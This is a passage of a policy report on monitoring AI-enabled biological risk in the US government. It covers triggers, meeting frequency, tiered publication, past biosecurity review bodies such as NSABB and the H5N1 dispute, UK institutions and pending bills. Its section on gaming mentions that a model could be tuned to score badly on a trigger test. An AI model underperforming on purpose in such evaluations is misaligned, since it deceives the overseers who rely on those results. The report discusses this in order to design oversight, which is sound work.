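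Officials who act against a company also need a careful written record. In June 2026 the Pentagon put WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does contract research and manufacturing for drug developers, on a list of Chinese military companies. According to the National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update*, the department justified the listing in one sentence. The 5.32 percent ownership stake cited against the company was actually the share of a fund's portfolio invested in it, and the fund owned closer to 0.001 percent of the company. A federal court blocked the listing in August, but customers and suppliers had cancelled contracts within weeks of the listing. The court's order is preliminary, and the Pentagon may list the company again with a better record. A request for stronger safeguards has less legal force than a listing, but news of the request could still drive away an AI developer's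 customers.

### What would need a new law

Agencies cannot impose general duties on private companies just because a trigger has occurred. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend mandatory biosecurity testing before release, monitoring for misuse after release, and incident reporting, with a body such as CAISI setting the standards. The Defense Production Act is a doubtful basis for a complete licensing or testing system. Congress would also have to act to stop dangerous gain-of-function research at institutions that take no federal money.

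Screening for private buyers is closer to becoming law. The stalled bill that Panjabi mentions appears to be S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on January 29, 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the June open letter calling for mandatory screening. The bill still has not passed, so the group should not count on a quick vote after an alarm.

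Congress could also write a trigger for emergency spending into law. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a trust fund for biological early warning that would release emergency money automatically, so officials would not have to ask Congress for it while still arguing about whether an outbreak was serious. Automatic spending suits disease surveillance better than AI testing because case counts are measurable, while AI test results need more interpretation.

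### How often the group should meet

How often the leading AI model changes gives a rough idea of how quickly the group's information goes out of date. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many test results into a single index of language model capability. It counted 17 changes of leader from February 2024 through June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

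At a rate of one change every seven weeks, about two changes would fall between quarterly meetings and about 30 within the July 2026 policy's four-year review cycle. The turnover has continued on at least one other index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

A new top-scoring model is often only slightly better than the last one. On Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are less than a third of a point apart, while the range of uncertainty around each score is more than 11 points wide. The total rise in the best score is a steadier guide. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a group that met every quarter would usually face modest changes of about 3.5 points, while one that waited for the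 four-year review could miss a rise of about 56 points, roughly seven times the 8-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open-weight models create a firmer deadline because nobody can recall them after people have downloaded them, whereas a company can add safeguards to a closed model. Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability the day after a quarterly meeting, the group would first discuss it three months later and might have only a month before an open model could do the same. With monthly meetings, it would have about three months.

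Any general index is only a rough guide to biological risk. A model can take the lead by improving at mathematics or programming while its biological ability stays the same. The index also omits most biological design tools, which, as Steph Guerra explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), produce DNA and RNA sequences instead of text. GLM-5.1 scored about 10 points below GPT-5.5 Pro on the index but did best in RAND's test of agents running biological software, in which Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks. Risk can also rise without a new leader, for example when a developer removes a safeguard or publishes a model's weights.

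A practical schedule would be a short monthly meeting of the core agencies, a full meeting every quarter, and an emergency meeting within three days of a trigger. The monthly meeting could take an hour if staff circulated a list of new models, test results and unresolved alarms beforehand. Any member should be able to call an emergency meeting, so that an agency that sees a warning does not have to wait for the next monthly meeting.

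### What to publish

The mandate doesn't require the group to publish anything, but if it publishes its findings, outside scientists can correct mistakes in them. In the WuXi AppTec case, the company's court challenge exposed errors in the government's reasoning. People are also more likely to trust a restriction on research if officials explain the reasons for it.

Publishing some findings would help attackers, however. A detailed account of how a design tool evades screening software would also show an attacker how to evade it. The secrecy that Monrad and colleagues want about individual DNA suppliers also makes sense for triggers. If the group announced that it would act after five suspicious orders, an attacker could stop at four. Companies would also share less if their test methods or customers' designs appeared in a public report. Scientists and officials had a similar argument in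 2011 and 2012 about whether to publish studies of H5N1.

A tiered report is a reasonable compromise, and the July 2026 policy contains a model for its public part. The independent review body must report publicly each year on its recommendations without releasing information that could compromise national security, laboratory security, business secrets or people's privacy. The monitoring group could do the same. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense describes a finding that shows how the tiers might work. In 2025, researchers used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins in ways that most commercial screening programs failed to detect.

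- The public report would say that the weakness exists, which agency is responsible for fixing it and what share of suppliers have installed the fix.
- A restricted report for suppliers and screening companies would explain which programs failed and how to correct them.
- A classified annex would hold the sequences themselves and any intelligence about people trying to exploit the weakness.

Officials might use the restricted tiers to hide findings that are embarrassing rather than dangerous. To make that harder, the group could record why it withheld each item and when it will reconsider the decision. It could also let an outside reviewer with a security clearance read everything. SecureBio's review of Anthropic's unredacted risk report is a precedent. SecureBio called that review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

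### Gaming and outdated triggers

The main objection to fixed triggers is that people adapt to them. A developer could tune a model to do badly on the test used as the trigger. An agency that dislikes the agreed action could argue that the evidence falls just short of the definition. An attacker could divide a dangerous design into pieces that look harmless separately. Gammack gives this last possibility as one reason to improve screening technology.

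Triggers can also go out of date. Two of Panjabi's three triggers concern people with little expertise or practical experience. A skilled team that used AI to design something new might set off only the trigger about DNA orders, and only if a supplier recognized the sequence. Officials with an approved list of triggers may also pay less attention to a danger that isn't on it.

Panjabi's triggers partly avoid the first problem because they describe events in the physical world, so a chatbot's answer to a dangerous question would not set one off. Changing a model's test score is easier than hiding that novices are completing laboratory work. The group could also publish the general trigger while keeping the test questions secret, and combine signals from sources that no single company controls.

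To keep triggers current, the group could make each one expire after six months unless members renew it. Members should also be free to act when no trigger has occurred. If a trigger occurs and the group decides against the agreed action, it should have to explain why in writing within a week.

These measures deal with outdated triggers better than with gaming, because AI companies will continue to supply much of the evidence. Case-by-case judgment would not solve gaming either, since a company could still withhold a bad result, and officials could ignore one without breaking any agreement. Fixed triggers are worth having for minor actions, such as a briefing or a new test, which can follow automatically. For major actions, such as export controls, a trigger should set a deadline for officials to decide whether to act.

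### A checklist for judging the monitoring

1. **Named owner.** Is there one official who calls the meetings and answers an urgent alert? In 2023 the Situation Room knew to notify Panjabi. CGSR reports that the White House's central coordination of biosecurity has since been stood down, so OSTP should name a person and a deputy.
2. **Dated product.** Does the group owe someone a report on a fixed date, and did the last one arrive on time?
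3. **Agreed triggers.** For each trigger, did members write down the event, the evidence required, the action, the responsible agency and the deadline before the event happened?
4. **Recorded decisions.** Can a reader find out what the group knew, what it decided and why, including when it decided to do nothing?
5. **Outside review.** In the past year, has someone independent of the member agencies read the full record, including the secret parts, and published a conclusion?

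## How earlier biosecurity review bodies worked and what they show

Between 1974 and 2024 the federal government tried five main ways of reviewing risky biology. Several lacked an item on the checklist above, such as a clear definition of what to report or a public record of decisions, so their histories help show which items matter in practice.

### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. In July 1974, soon after the technique appeared, leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on some experiments until someone had assessed the dangers. NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October, using the health department's general authority to appoint advisers. Scientists agreed on safety principles at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and NIH issued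 its first guidelines in 1976.

The guidelines sorted experiments by risk. The riskiest needed the committee's review and the NIH director's approval, while a biosafety committee at the scientist's own institution could handle many of the others. The national committee began as a group of scientists, and NIH later added members from fields such as law and ethics. The national committee met in public, and NIH published proposed rule changes for comment. As experience suggested that most of the work was safe, NIH relaxed the guidelines in several rounds, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

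The committee then turned to human gene therapy. NIH left the approval of individual trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1997. The committee kept a role in reviewing trials until 2019, when NIH turned it into the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, which advises on emerging biotechnologies.

The local biosafety committees have outlasted the national one. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) notes that since June 2025 NIH has expected institutions to post the committees' meeting minutes online, including the reasoning behind their risk assessments. The monitoring group could search these minutes for experiments with AI-designed sequences without asking permission. The minutes could show how often such designs reach a laboratory, but they would not cover projects done entirely on a computer.

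### The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity

The health department created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004 to advise the government on research that people could misuse. It is a federal advisory committee of outside experts. Officials decide what to ask it, and its advice is not binding. The board's charter, posted on NIH's web page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, allows up to 25 voting members and requires public notice of every meeting, although the health secretary can close part of one. The board has published reports and minutes, such as *Meeting Minutes* (2022).

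Some of the board's most influential work concerned whole classes of research. In the fall of 2014, the government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza or two dangerous coronaviruses more harmful or contagious. NIH identified 21 affected projects. In 2016, the board advised that a small subset of gain-of-function research needed an extra review before funding, and the White House issued guidance for such reviews in January 2017. The board also asked the government to consider overseeing this research regardless of who funds it, which federal policy still does not do.

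In February 2022 NIH asked the board to evaluate the rules again. The board published its proposals in March 2023, and a new federal policy followed in May 2024.

The board's status is unclear. Its charter was still on NIH's website in September 2026, but that does not show that the board is meeting. The charter lapses after two years unless officials renew it. The July 2026 policy gives the board no task.

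### The H5N1 publication dispute

The board's hardest case began with two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infects people, but about 60 percent of those known to have caught it by early 2012 had died. In NIH-funded research, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study influenza. According to NIH's *Meeting of the NSABB to Review Manuscripts on H5N1 Transmissibility Research* (2012), the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* in October 2011.

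#### The first recommendation

The government asked the board whether the journals should publish the work. The members unanimously recommended publishing the main conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. They called this "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences". The health department agreed, according to official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). It announced the advice on December 20, 2011, and passed it to the researchers and editors, who were free to ignore it.

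The advice depended on a secure way to share the missing details with people who had a legitimate need for them, such as health officials in countries with H5N1, who could use them to look for dangerous changes in wild viruses. No such system existed, so the government promised one. On January 20, 2012, the researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of work, and the pause eventually lasted about a year. The journals also held the papers back.

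In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to read the full and shortened versions under tight security. They concluded that shortening the papers would not work. Nobody could quickly build a system for sharing the omitted details that satisfied the laws of many countries, and knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing because the methods were not new. They preferred full publication, but only after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

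#### The reversal

The board met again in closed session on March 29 and 30. This time the members had revised papers, unpublished data about the virus in the field and a classified security briefing, and they could question both researchers. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after scientific corrections.

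NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) shows that the majority and minority disagreed mainly about the facts. The majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. The minority thought Fouchier's viruses did appear to have both properties. The majority also expected the findings to improve surveillance of wild viruses, but the minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently and that existing surveillance was too weak to benefit soon.

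People who took part gave different reasons for the reversal. Kawaoka told Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the members had come to understand the work's value for public health. But Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted no, wrote in a leaked letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to bring about a reversal. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012), he also complained that the board had only postponed the problem until the next paper.

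Osterholm had lost the vote, which is a reason to be cautious about his complaint, and the new evidence could have changed members' minds without any pressure. But the board's report lists only the kinds of experts the board heard from, not who chose them, so readers can't use it to confirm or rule out his complaint.

On April 20 NIH Director Francis Collins announced that he and the health secretary accepted the board's advice. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

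#### What late review could not do

The dispute is strong evidence against reviewing research only after it is finished. By the time the board met, the viruses existed and people outside the two teams had read the papers, so the board could advise only on how much to print. The board wrote in its report that scientists and officials should identify such problems early, not after the experiments, "let alone when a manuscript is ready for publication".

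The dispute does not show whether publication was the right choice. GAO reported in 2026 that experts still did not broadly agree on how far such research had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

### Institutional review under the 2012 and 2014 policies

The government released its first policy on dual use research of concern in the same week as the board's second meeting. The board had proposed a framework for such oversight in 2007, and its report said the urgency of the H5N1 debate helped shape the eventual policy.

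The 2012 policy was a White House instruction to funding agencies, and it did not create any new legal powers. A project counted as dual use research of concern if it passed three tests:

- It involved at least one of 15 listed microbes and toxins.
- Scientists could reasonably expect it to have one of seven listed effects, such as making the microbe more transmissible.
- Someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat.

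The July 2026 policy kept nearly the same seven effects.

Funding agencies reviewed their own projects. They could ask for changes to the experiments, add safety measures or negotiate how the scientists would communicate the results. If those steps were not enough, agencies could request voluntary cuts to a paper, classify the research or withdraw the money.

The 2014 policy added a review at the scientist's institution. Any institution that received federal life sciences money and worked with one of the 15 agents had to have an institutional review entity, which could be its existing biosafety committee. Researchers identified work that might qualify, the review entity assessed the risks and wrote a plan to reduce them, and the funding agency approved the plan.

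The public learned little about the results. Agencies regularly reported the number of projects for each microbe and type of experiment to the president's homeland security adviser, but did not publish these reports. NIH officials told GAO that NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024. That range counts the work that needed checking, whether or not it was dangerous.

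### The health department's review from 2017

The "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight" (P3CO) process covered a smaller and more dangerous class of research. The health department set it up in 2017 by adopting a framework based on the White House guidance. It applied to research expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Such a pathogen is a microbe that someone has made more contagious or more harmful, and that could probably spread widely among people and cause serious illness or death. The framework did not cover microbes found in nature, routine surveillance or some vaccine work.

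GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes the review process. Staff at a funding agency such as NIH looked for proposals that might qualify and referred them to a review group of health department officials, coordinated by ASPR. The group applied eight criteria, including whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well, and then made a recommendation. The funding agency could reject the recommendation but had to report its decision to the group and to OSTP.

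The group reviewed four projects, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*. In 2018, the group found two influenza projects acceptable, with changes to reduce the risks, and NIH released the money in 2019. NIH referred a third project in 2019 and a fourth in 2024. The group decided that the parts of both projects involving enhanced pathogens were not acceptable as proposed. NIH paid for the rest of the third project and for none of the fourth.

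According to GAO's 2023 account, however, the review group found the third project acceptable with extra safety measures, and NIH funded it after the scientists switched to other methods. NIH did not fund the enhanced-pathogen work in either account, but the two differ on whether the reviewers had rejected it. The public summary does not include the group's written recommendation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

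Four reviews in about seven years is a small number, but it does not measure the policy's whole effect. Staff at the NIH institute that funds most of this research could also give scientists the choice of removing the dangerous part of a proposal or submitting a new one, and neither outcome would appear in the count. The number could also be low because agencies failed to refer projects that qualified.

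### What the Government Accountability Office found

GAO judged the P3CO process against five features of good oversight: the ability to perform reviews, transparency, technical expertise, independence and the authority to enforce rules. It found shortcomings in the first two, and it could not judge the reviewers' expertise because of the lack of transparency.

The problem with performing reviews was that agencies had to refer research "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen, but the framework did not explain how likely that outcome had to be. One expert told GAO that some readers might take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others to mean "certain". NIH officials considered the criteria clear, but the institute responsible for all the referrals had written its own guidance telling staff to include doubtful cases.

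GAO objected that the department did not disclose the reviewers' qualifications or explain how they applied the criteria. The review group's chair said the secrecy protected members' privacy and safety. Officials told GAO that some staff had received threats because people thought they were involved in gain-of-function research. GAO proposed that the department publish the reviewers' areas of expertise and qualifications without revealing sensitive information. The monitoring group could do the same if its members face similar threats.

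The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* notes that two of GAO's three recommendations concerned P3CO and the third concerned the select agent program. The third arose from experience with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Officials told GAO that adding the virus to the select agent list would have burdened the clinics and laboratories fighting the pandemic. The law lets the department waive the list's requirements in a public health emergency for only 60 days. Listing a new danger can therefore obstruct the response to it, and the monitoring group should consider this before recommending that agencies list one.

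The health department had not carried out the two P3CO recommendations by December 2025. This was unusual, since it and other departments had carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations that GAO made on pathogen research over the previous decade. In January 2026 GAO also recommended that the department publish the outcomes of its agencies' risk reviews and the number of higher-risk projects they support. Officials at ASPR and the CDC favoured releasing some general information of this kind, but the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

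### The 2024 policy

The May 2024 policy tried to combine the earlier systems into one. It was again a White House policy that worked through funding conditions. Researchers assessed their own proposals, a committee at their institution checked the assessment, and the funding agency decided what conditions to impose. Work that might produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen also went to a panel at the agency's parent department.

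The design addressed a common complaint that scientists had to follow overlapping rules. It was never properly tested, because the president ordered its replacement just before it was due to take effect. The July 2026 policy replaced it, along with the 2012 and 2014 policies and the White House guidance behind P3CO.

### Judging single cases and watching a field

| Body or process | Who took part | What set off a review | What it could decide | What it published |
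|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA committee, 1974–2019 | Scientists, later with members from law, ethics and other fields | A high-risk experiment, a gene therapy trial or a proposed rule change | Advice to the NIH director | Minutes and proposed rule changes |
| NSABB, from 2004 | Up to 25 voting members, mostly outside experts | A request from officials | Advice only | Reports and minutes |
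| 2012 and 2014 policies | Funding agencies and committees at institutions | A listed agent together with a listed effect | Safety conditions, or loss of funding | Almost nothing |
| P3CO, from 2017 | Health department officials, unnamed | A referral from a funding agency | Advice to that agency | Short summaries of four projects |
| 2024 policy | Institutions, agencies and department panels | A researcher's assessment, checked by others | Funding conditions or refusal | No record, because the government replaced it so soon |
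| Monitoring group, from 2026 | Officials from unspecified agencies | Nothing specific, since monitoring is continuous | Nothing | Nothing required |

The earlier bodies mostly judged proposals or papers that others brought to them, while the monitoring group has to find its own subjects. Two of the earlier bodies also worked on whole fields, which makes the difference smaller.

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee is the closest precedent for the monitoring group. It followed a new technology for years and helped NIH revise its guidelines as evidence accumulated. But the monitoring group has no guidelines of its own, so it would have to propose changes to rules set by others.

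NSABB's work on synthetic genomics, the construction of whole genomes from chemically made DNA, shows how slowly advice about a field can take effect when the board giving it cannot make anyone act. The board identified the danger early, reporting in 2006 that people might make dangerous viruses from ordered DNA without a sample of the virus. It recommended that the government develop a way for suppliers to screen orders. The health department published voluntary guidance in 2010, but the White House did not require federally funded scientists to use certified suppliers until November 2026, almost 20 years after the board's report.

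The recombinant DNA committee's successor had a role in horizon scanning, which means looking for potential problems with technologies that are not yet common. NIH also asked it for detailed studies, including one on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. That study took more than a year. The arrangement suits broad ethical and safety questions, but it is too slow for assessing an AI model that may be out of date within months. The committee also advised only NIH, while the monitoring group's findings could concern more than a dozen agencies.

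The reports under the 2012 policy are another partial precedent. They gave one White House official a regular count of sensitive projects across the government, sorted by microbe and type of experiment. Such a count can reveal a trend that no single grant would show. The monitoring group could ask funding agencies for a similar count of projects that train biological design tools or build AI-generated sequences. It could then publish the totals.

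### Lessons for the monitoring group

Earlier reviewers often influenced decisions without the power to make them. The health department accepted both pieces of NSABB's advice on the H5N1 papers, although the two recommendations contradicted each other. NIH is not known to have funded any enhanced-pathogen work that the P3CO group had rejected. In each case, however, an official had a decision to make and needed advice on it. The monitoring group's lack of formal power is therefore less worrying than the fact that no one has to respond to its findings. OSTP could fix this by naming an official at each agency who must reply in writing within 30 days.

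The government also seems to act on advice faster when people are waiting for a decision. The White House issued guidance about eight months after NSABB's 2016 report, while researchers were waiting for the funding pause to end. The screening guidance that followed the 2006 report took nearly four years, and no funding depended on it. Two cases on different subjects cannot prove the point, but the group would probably get quicker answers by linking a finding to a scheduled decision, such as the renewal of a grant program or the next revision of NIST's screening standard.

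GAO's criticism of "reasonably anticipated" also applies to the word "advancements" in the group's mandate. If each agency decides what counts, the CDC might report only finished experiments while the Department of Energy reports every new model. A one-page list of examples and an instruction to report doubtful cases would help. The instruction would produce some unnecessary reports, but staff can discard those more easily than they can find advancements an agency never reported.

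The H5N1 dispute suggests that the group should review AI tools before developers release them. An open-weight model, like a published paper, can't be taken back, and if a few details are removed, a skilled person may be able to replace them. The useful time to ask questions is when a developer is choosing the training data or planning the release. Agencies could put those questions in grant applications for federally funded tools, but the group would depend on developers' cooperation for private ones.

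Osterholm's complaint suggests that the checklist's item on recorded decisions should also cover who chose the experts the group heard. The record should also include dissenting members' reasons. Readers can still compare NSABB's two positions from 2012 because its report includes the minority's reasons.

The group should not measure its success by how many cases it handles. P3CO's count of four cases did not include any scientist who dropped risky work before a review. If a developer changes a design tool after a call from the group, someone should record the change, or a later auditor may conclude that the group achieved nothing.

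### Whether AI changes too fast for these lessons

A sceptic could say this history is a poor guide because the earlier bodies had more time. The H5N1 papers took about six months to go from submission to a government decision. At the recent rate, the leading AI model would change three or four times in that period. P3CO reviewed four projects in about seven years, and there are now more than a thousand biological design tools. A committee that copied either process would be reviewing models that people had stopped using.

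The earlier reviewers could also intervene with questions at two points, because scientists needed a grant to do their experiments and a journal to publish them. A company can train an AI model with its own money and put it online in an afternoon. None of the five arrangements shows how to review developers who need neither a grant nor a journal.

These are strong objections to reviewing AI tools one at a time, and the monitoring group should not do this. They are weaker objections to the other lessons, because faster technology makes it more important to settle definitions and responsibilities before a warning comes, and makes late review even less useful than it was in 2012.

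The recombinant DNA committee's record is some evidence that reviewers can keep up with a new technology if they can change the rules as they learn. But the committee mostly dealt with scientists who wanted NIH funding and had themselves asked for guidance. AI developers have given the government some access to their models but can withdraw it, so the precedent applies least to private companies.

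## Other ways to organise the work: the United Kingdom and proposals in Congress

The United Kingdom monitors AI and biology through a testing institute, a strategy run from the centre of government and a planned laboratory. In the United States, several bills would give parts of the work a legal basis. Both approaches are alternatives to relying on a group whose only basis is OSTP's promise to convene it.

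### Britain's testing institute and its biosecurity strategy

The AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced AI models for the British government. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This is close to the monitoring group's job, but the institute covers far more than biology. It published its first Frontier Trends Report in December 2025, whereas its American counterpart, CAISI, has stopped publishing its findings.

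The Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments, leads it. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published in July, shows how the leadership works in practice:

- Each of the strategy's 15 outcomes has at least one lead department. The science department leads the outcome on responsible innovation, which includes most of the work on AI and biology.
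- Senior officials from across government meet every quarter. A separate group of chief scientists also meets quarterly to challenge the policy.
- Departments report on their progress twice a year, and the results go into a central database.
- The government publishes a yearly account of what it has done and what it intends to do in the next 12 months.

The strategy also produced the Biothreats Radar, which 14 departments and agencies use. It tracks outbreaks in people, animals and plants, not AI models. Officials used it in 2026 when hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship. It could help them notice an AI-assisted attack once a microbe was spreading, but it would not warn them that a new model had made such an attack easier.

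OSTP could adopt Britain's quarterly meetings, lead departments and yearly report without a new law. These would give the monitoring group an owner and a product with a set date, the first two items on the checklist for judging it. But the British government assesses its own progress. In its 2026 report, it judged every medium-term commitment to be on track for 2028 and withheld some activities for security reasons, so outsiders cannot fully check that judgement.

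Britain has also not settled important questions about legal powers. Its guidance on screening DNA orders is voluntary, and in July the government was still deciding whether to put it into law. Keir Starmer's government, which has since left office, also promised to examine options for legislation on the dual-use risks of AI in biology "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

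In October 2026 the British government announced a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. It brings the country's public health, animal health and defence laboratories together with a new organisation, the AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, the lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

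The lab will therefore build defences, while the AI Security Institute monitors the models. The government gave the institute an extra £120 million in the same package and set aside another £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees this as part of a wider strategy of creating institutions outside existing departments to research, monitor and use AI.

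The lab has £100 million of public money (about $134 million). OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has committed up to £100 million in model credits, along with access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research but has promised only to "look to provide" access to its models.

The companies' share could be two-thirds of the total, but the lab cannot use model credits to pay a virologist or buy a sequencing machine. Public money will probably have to cover most of the staff and laboratory work. The credits are also valued at the price the company charges, which may be well above the cost of running the model.

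These companies also build models that could make biological attacks easier. A lab that relies on their products might hesitate to publish evidence that one of those models had increased the danger, or that a competitor's model worked better. If the lab builds its software around one company's model, switching when the credits run out would also be expensive. The two sides know each other well. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser.

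The lab has reason to accept the help because it is meant to use the most capable AI, which only a few companies make. The conflict of interest is also less serious for an organisation that designs vaccines than for one that decides whether a model is safe. Britain has kept those jobs separate, which is the best protection in the arrangement. The lab could add further protection by publishing the terms of the companies' support and by testing its main tools on at least one model from a developer that does not support it.

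It is too early to judge the lab by results. The announcement did not name a director, a site or an opening date, and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that details of the lab's remit and operations had yet to emerge.

### What the proposals in Congress would do

Bills that have not become law when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027 lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. In mid-November the Congressional Research Service was already discussing S. 3952 and S. 4363 as ideas for the next Congress, and NTI hoped the next Congress would pass a combined version of the two screening bills early in its term.

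| Proposal | Main duty | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| S. 4363 | Agencies analyse the risks of engineering biology in the next biodefense threat assessment and recommend changes | Senate homeland security committee, April 2026 |
| S. 3952 | NIST sets up an AI centre by law and, with the Department of Energy, runs a voluntary testing program | Senate commerce committee, with a corrected printing in March 2026 |
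| S. 3741 | The Commerce Department makes suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen orders and customers, whoever is buying | Senate commerce committee, January 2026 |
| H.R. 10197 | Improves the security of DNA and RNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce | House energy and commerce committee, August 2026 |
| National Biotechnology Coordination Office | A director in the Executive Office of the President coordinates agencies' biotechnology policy | Recommended in April 2025, and apparently not enacted |

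#### A threat assessment for Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (2026), S. 4363, would add one analysis to a biodefense threat assessment that agencies already update every two years. The agencies would have to describe the threat, identify gaps in existing powers, and propose legislation with an estimate of the money needed. They would also have to consult life scientists who have had no federal grant or contract for five years, a group that the funding rules mostly do not cover. The analysis would be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary.

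The bill does not mention AI, but its definition of risk includes the misuse of "methods, tools, or information" related to engineering biology, which could cover a biological design tool. The bill's main weakness is that the analysis would happen only once. It would also revive yearly briefings to Congress on the national biodefense strategy, which were legally required until March 2025.

The text of S. 4363 refers to the annual defense act for fiscal year 2027, which suggests that its sponsors, Senators Tim Kaine and Ted Budd, hoped to attach it to that act. A provision can become law this way even if the original bill never leaves committee, so anyone tracking the bill should also check the final defense act.

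#### A permanent testing centre

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) would require NIST to establish an AI centre within 90 days. The centre would examine safeguards against the use of AI to develop biological weapons, among many other subjects, and meet with agencies and companies twice a year. A testing program would begin within a year and could use classified facilities at the national laboratories. NIST and the Department of Energy would have to consider whether the program's tests suit models trained mainly on biological sequences.

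Testing would remain voluntary, and the bill gives the centre no new enforcement powers. In 2025, Pannu asked Congress to go further and give CAISI the authority to define the narrow set of biological models that pose risks to society, and the resources to track them.

The bill could also make the monitoring group's work harder. If a company marked material as confidential, only that company and the centre could see it. Other agencies could receive combined results with identifying details removed, so an official at the CDC might learn that "several models" had improved at giving laboratory advice but not which ones. At present, CAISI can negotiate wider sharing in each of its agreements.

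The proposal has support from both parties but has not passed. A Senate committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk, but the sponsors had to start again in February 2026. House members have drafted their own versions, including the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would also establish an AI centre by law.

#### Screening for every buyer

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would cover sales to the private buyers whom the November 2026 screening policy leaves out. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to anyone in the United States. The department would have to review the rules at least every two years. A court could order an offending company to pay up to $750,000, and an individual up to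 $500,000.

The rules would also create a way to detect dangerous orders that a customer has split among several suppliers, while protecting customers' privacy. The bill would help the monitoring group most by making its data more complete, because suppliers with only private customers would have to screen orders too.

Within 90 days, the bill would also require OSTP to assess federal oversight of biosafety and biosecurity and write a plan to improve it. A report to Congress would be due within another 90 days, with a view on whether the country needs a new government entity. The monitoring group could supply evidence for that report.

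Senator Cotton's office lists several synthesis companies among the bill's supporters, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies.

PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* shows that the House bill went to committee on August 31, which left little time to pass it. NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants the combined version to cover resellers, manufacturers of benchtop machines and sales to foreign customers. It also wants NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

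H.R. 3029, a more modest bill, has advanced further than any of these. It reached the Senate on July 21, 2026, after passing the House, according to BillTrack50. The bill would have the government develop best practices and technical standards for screening. Such standards are easier to agree on than legal duties, but they would not require private suppliers to screen anyone.

#### A coordination office

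The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, recommended creating a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in its April 2025 report. The president would appoint a director to coordinate agencies' work on biotechnology competition and regulation. Members of both chambers introduced bills that month to create the office.

This is the only one of the proposals that would create a permanent coordinator inside the White House, but the commission's main aim was to keep the United States ahead of China in biotechnology. A director whose success depends on faster growth in the industry would have a reason to play down its risks. If Congress creates the office, it should assign risk monitoring to a deputy who reports separately to the committees that oversee the office.

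Putting existing policy into law would not necessarily help the monitoring group either. AIP's *Executive Order 14292 Act of 2025* tracks a House bill to codify the order behind the July 2026 policy. The bill would not change the group's position, because the group is promised in the policy but not in the order.

### Comparing the three designs

| | Group convened by the White House | Technical institute | Office set up by statute |
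|---|---|---|---|
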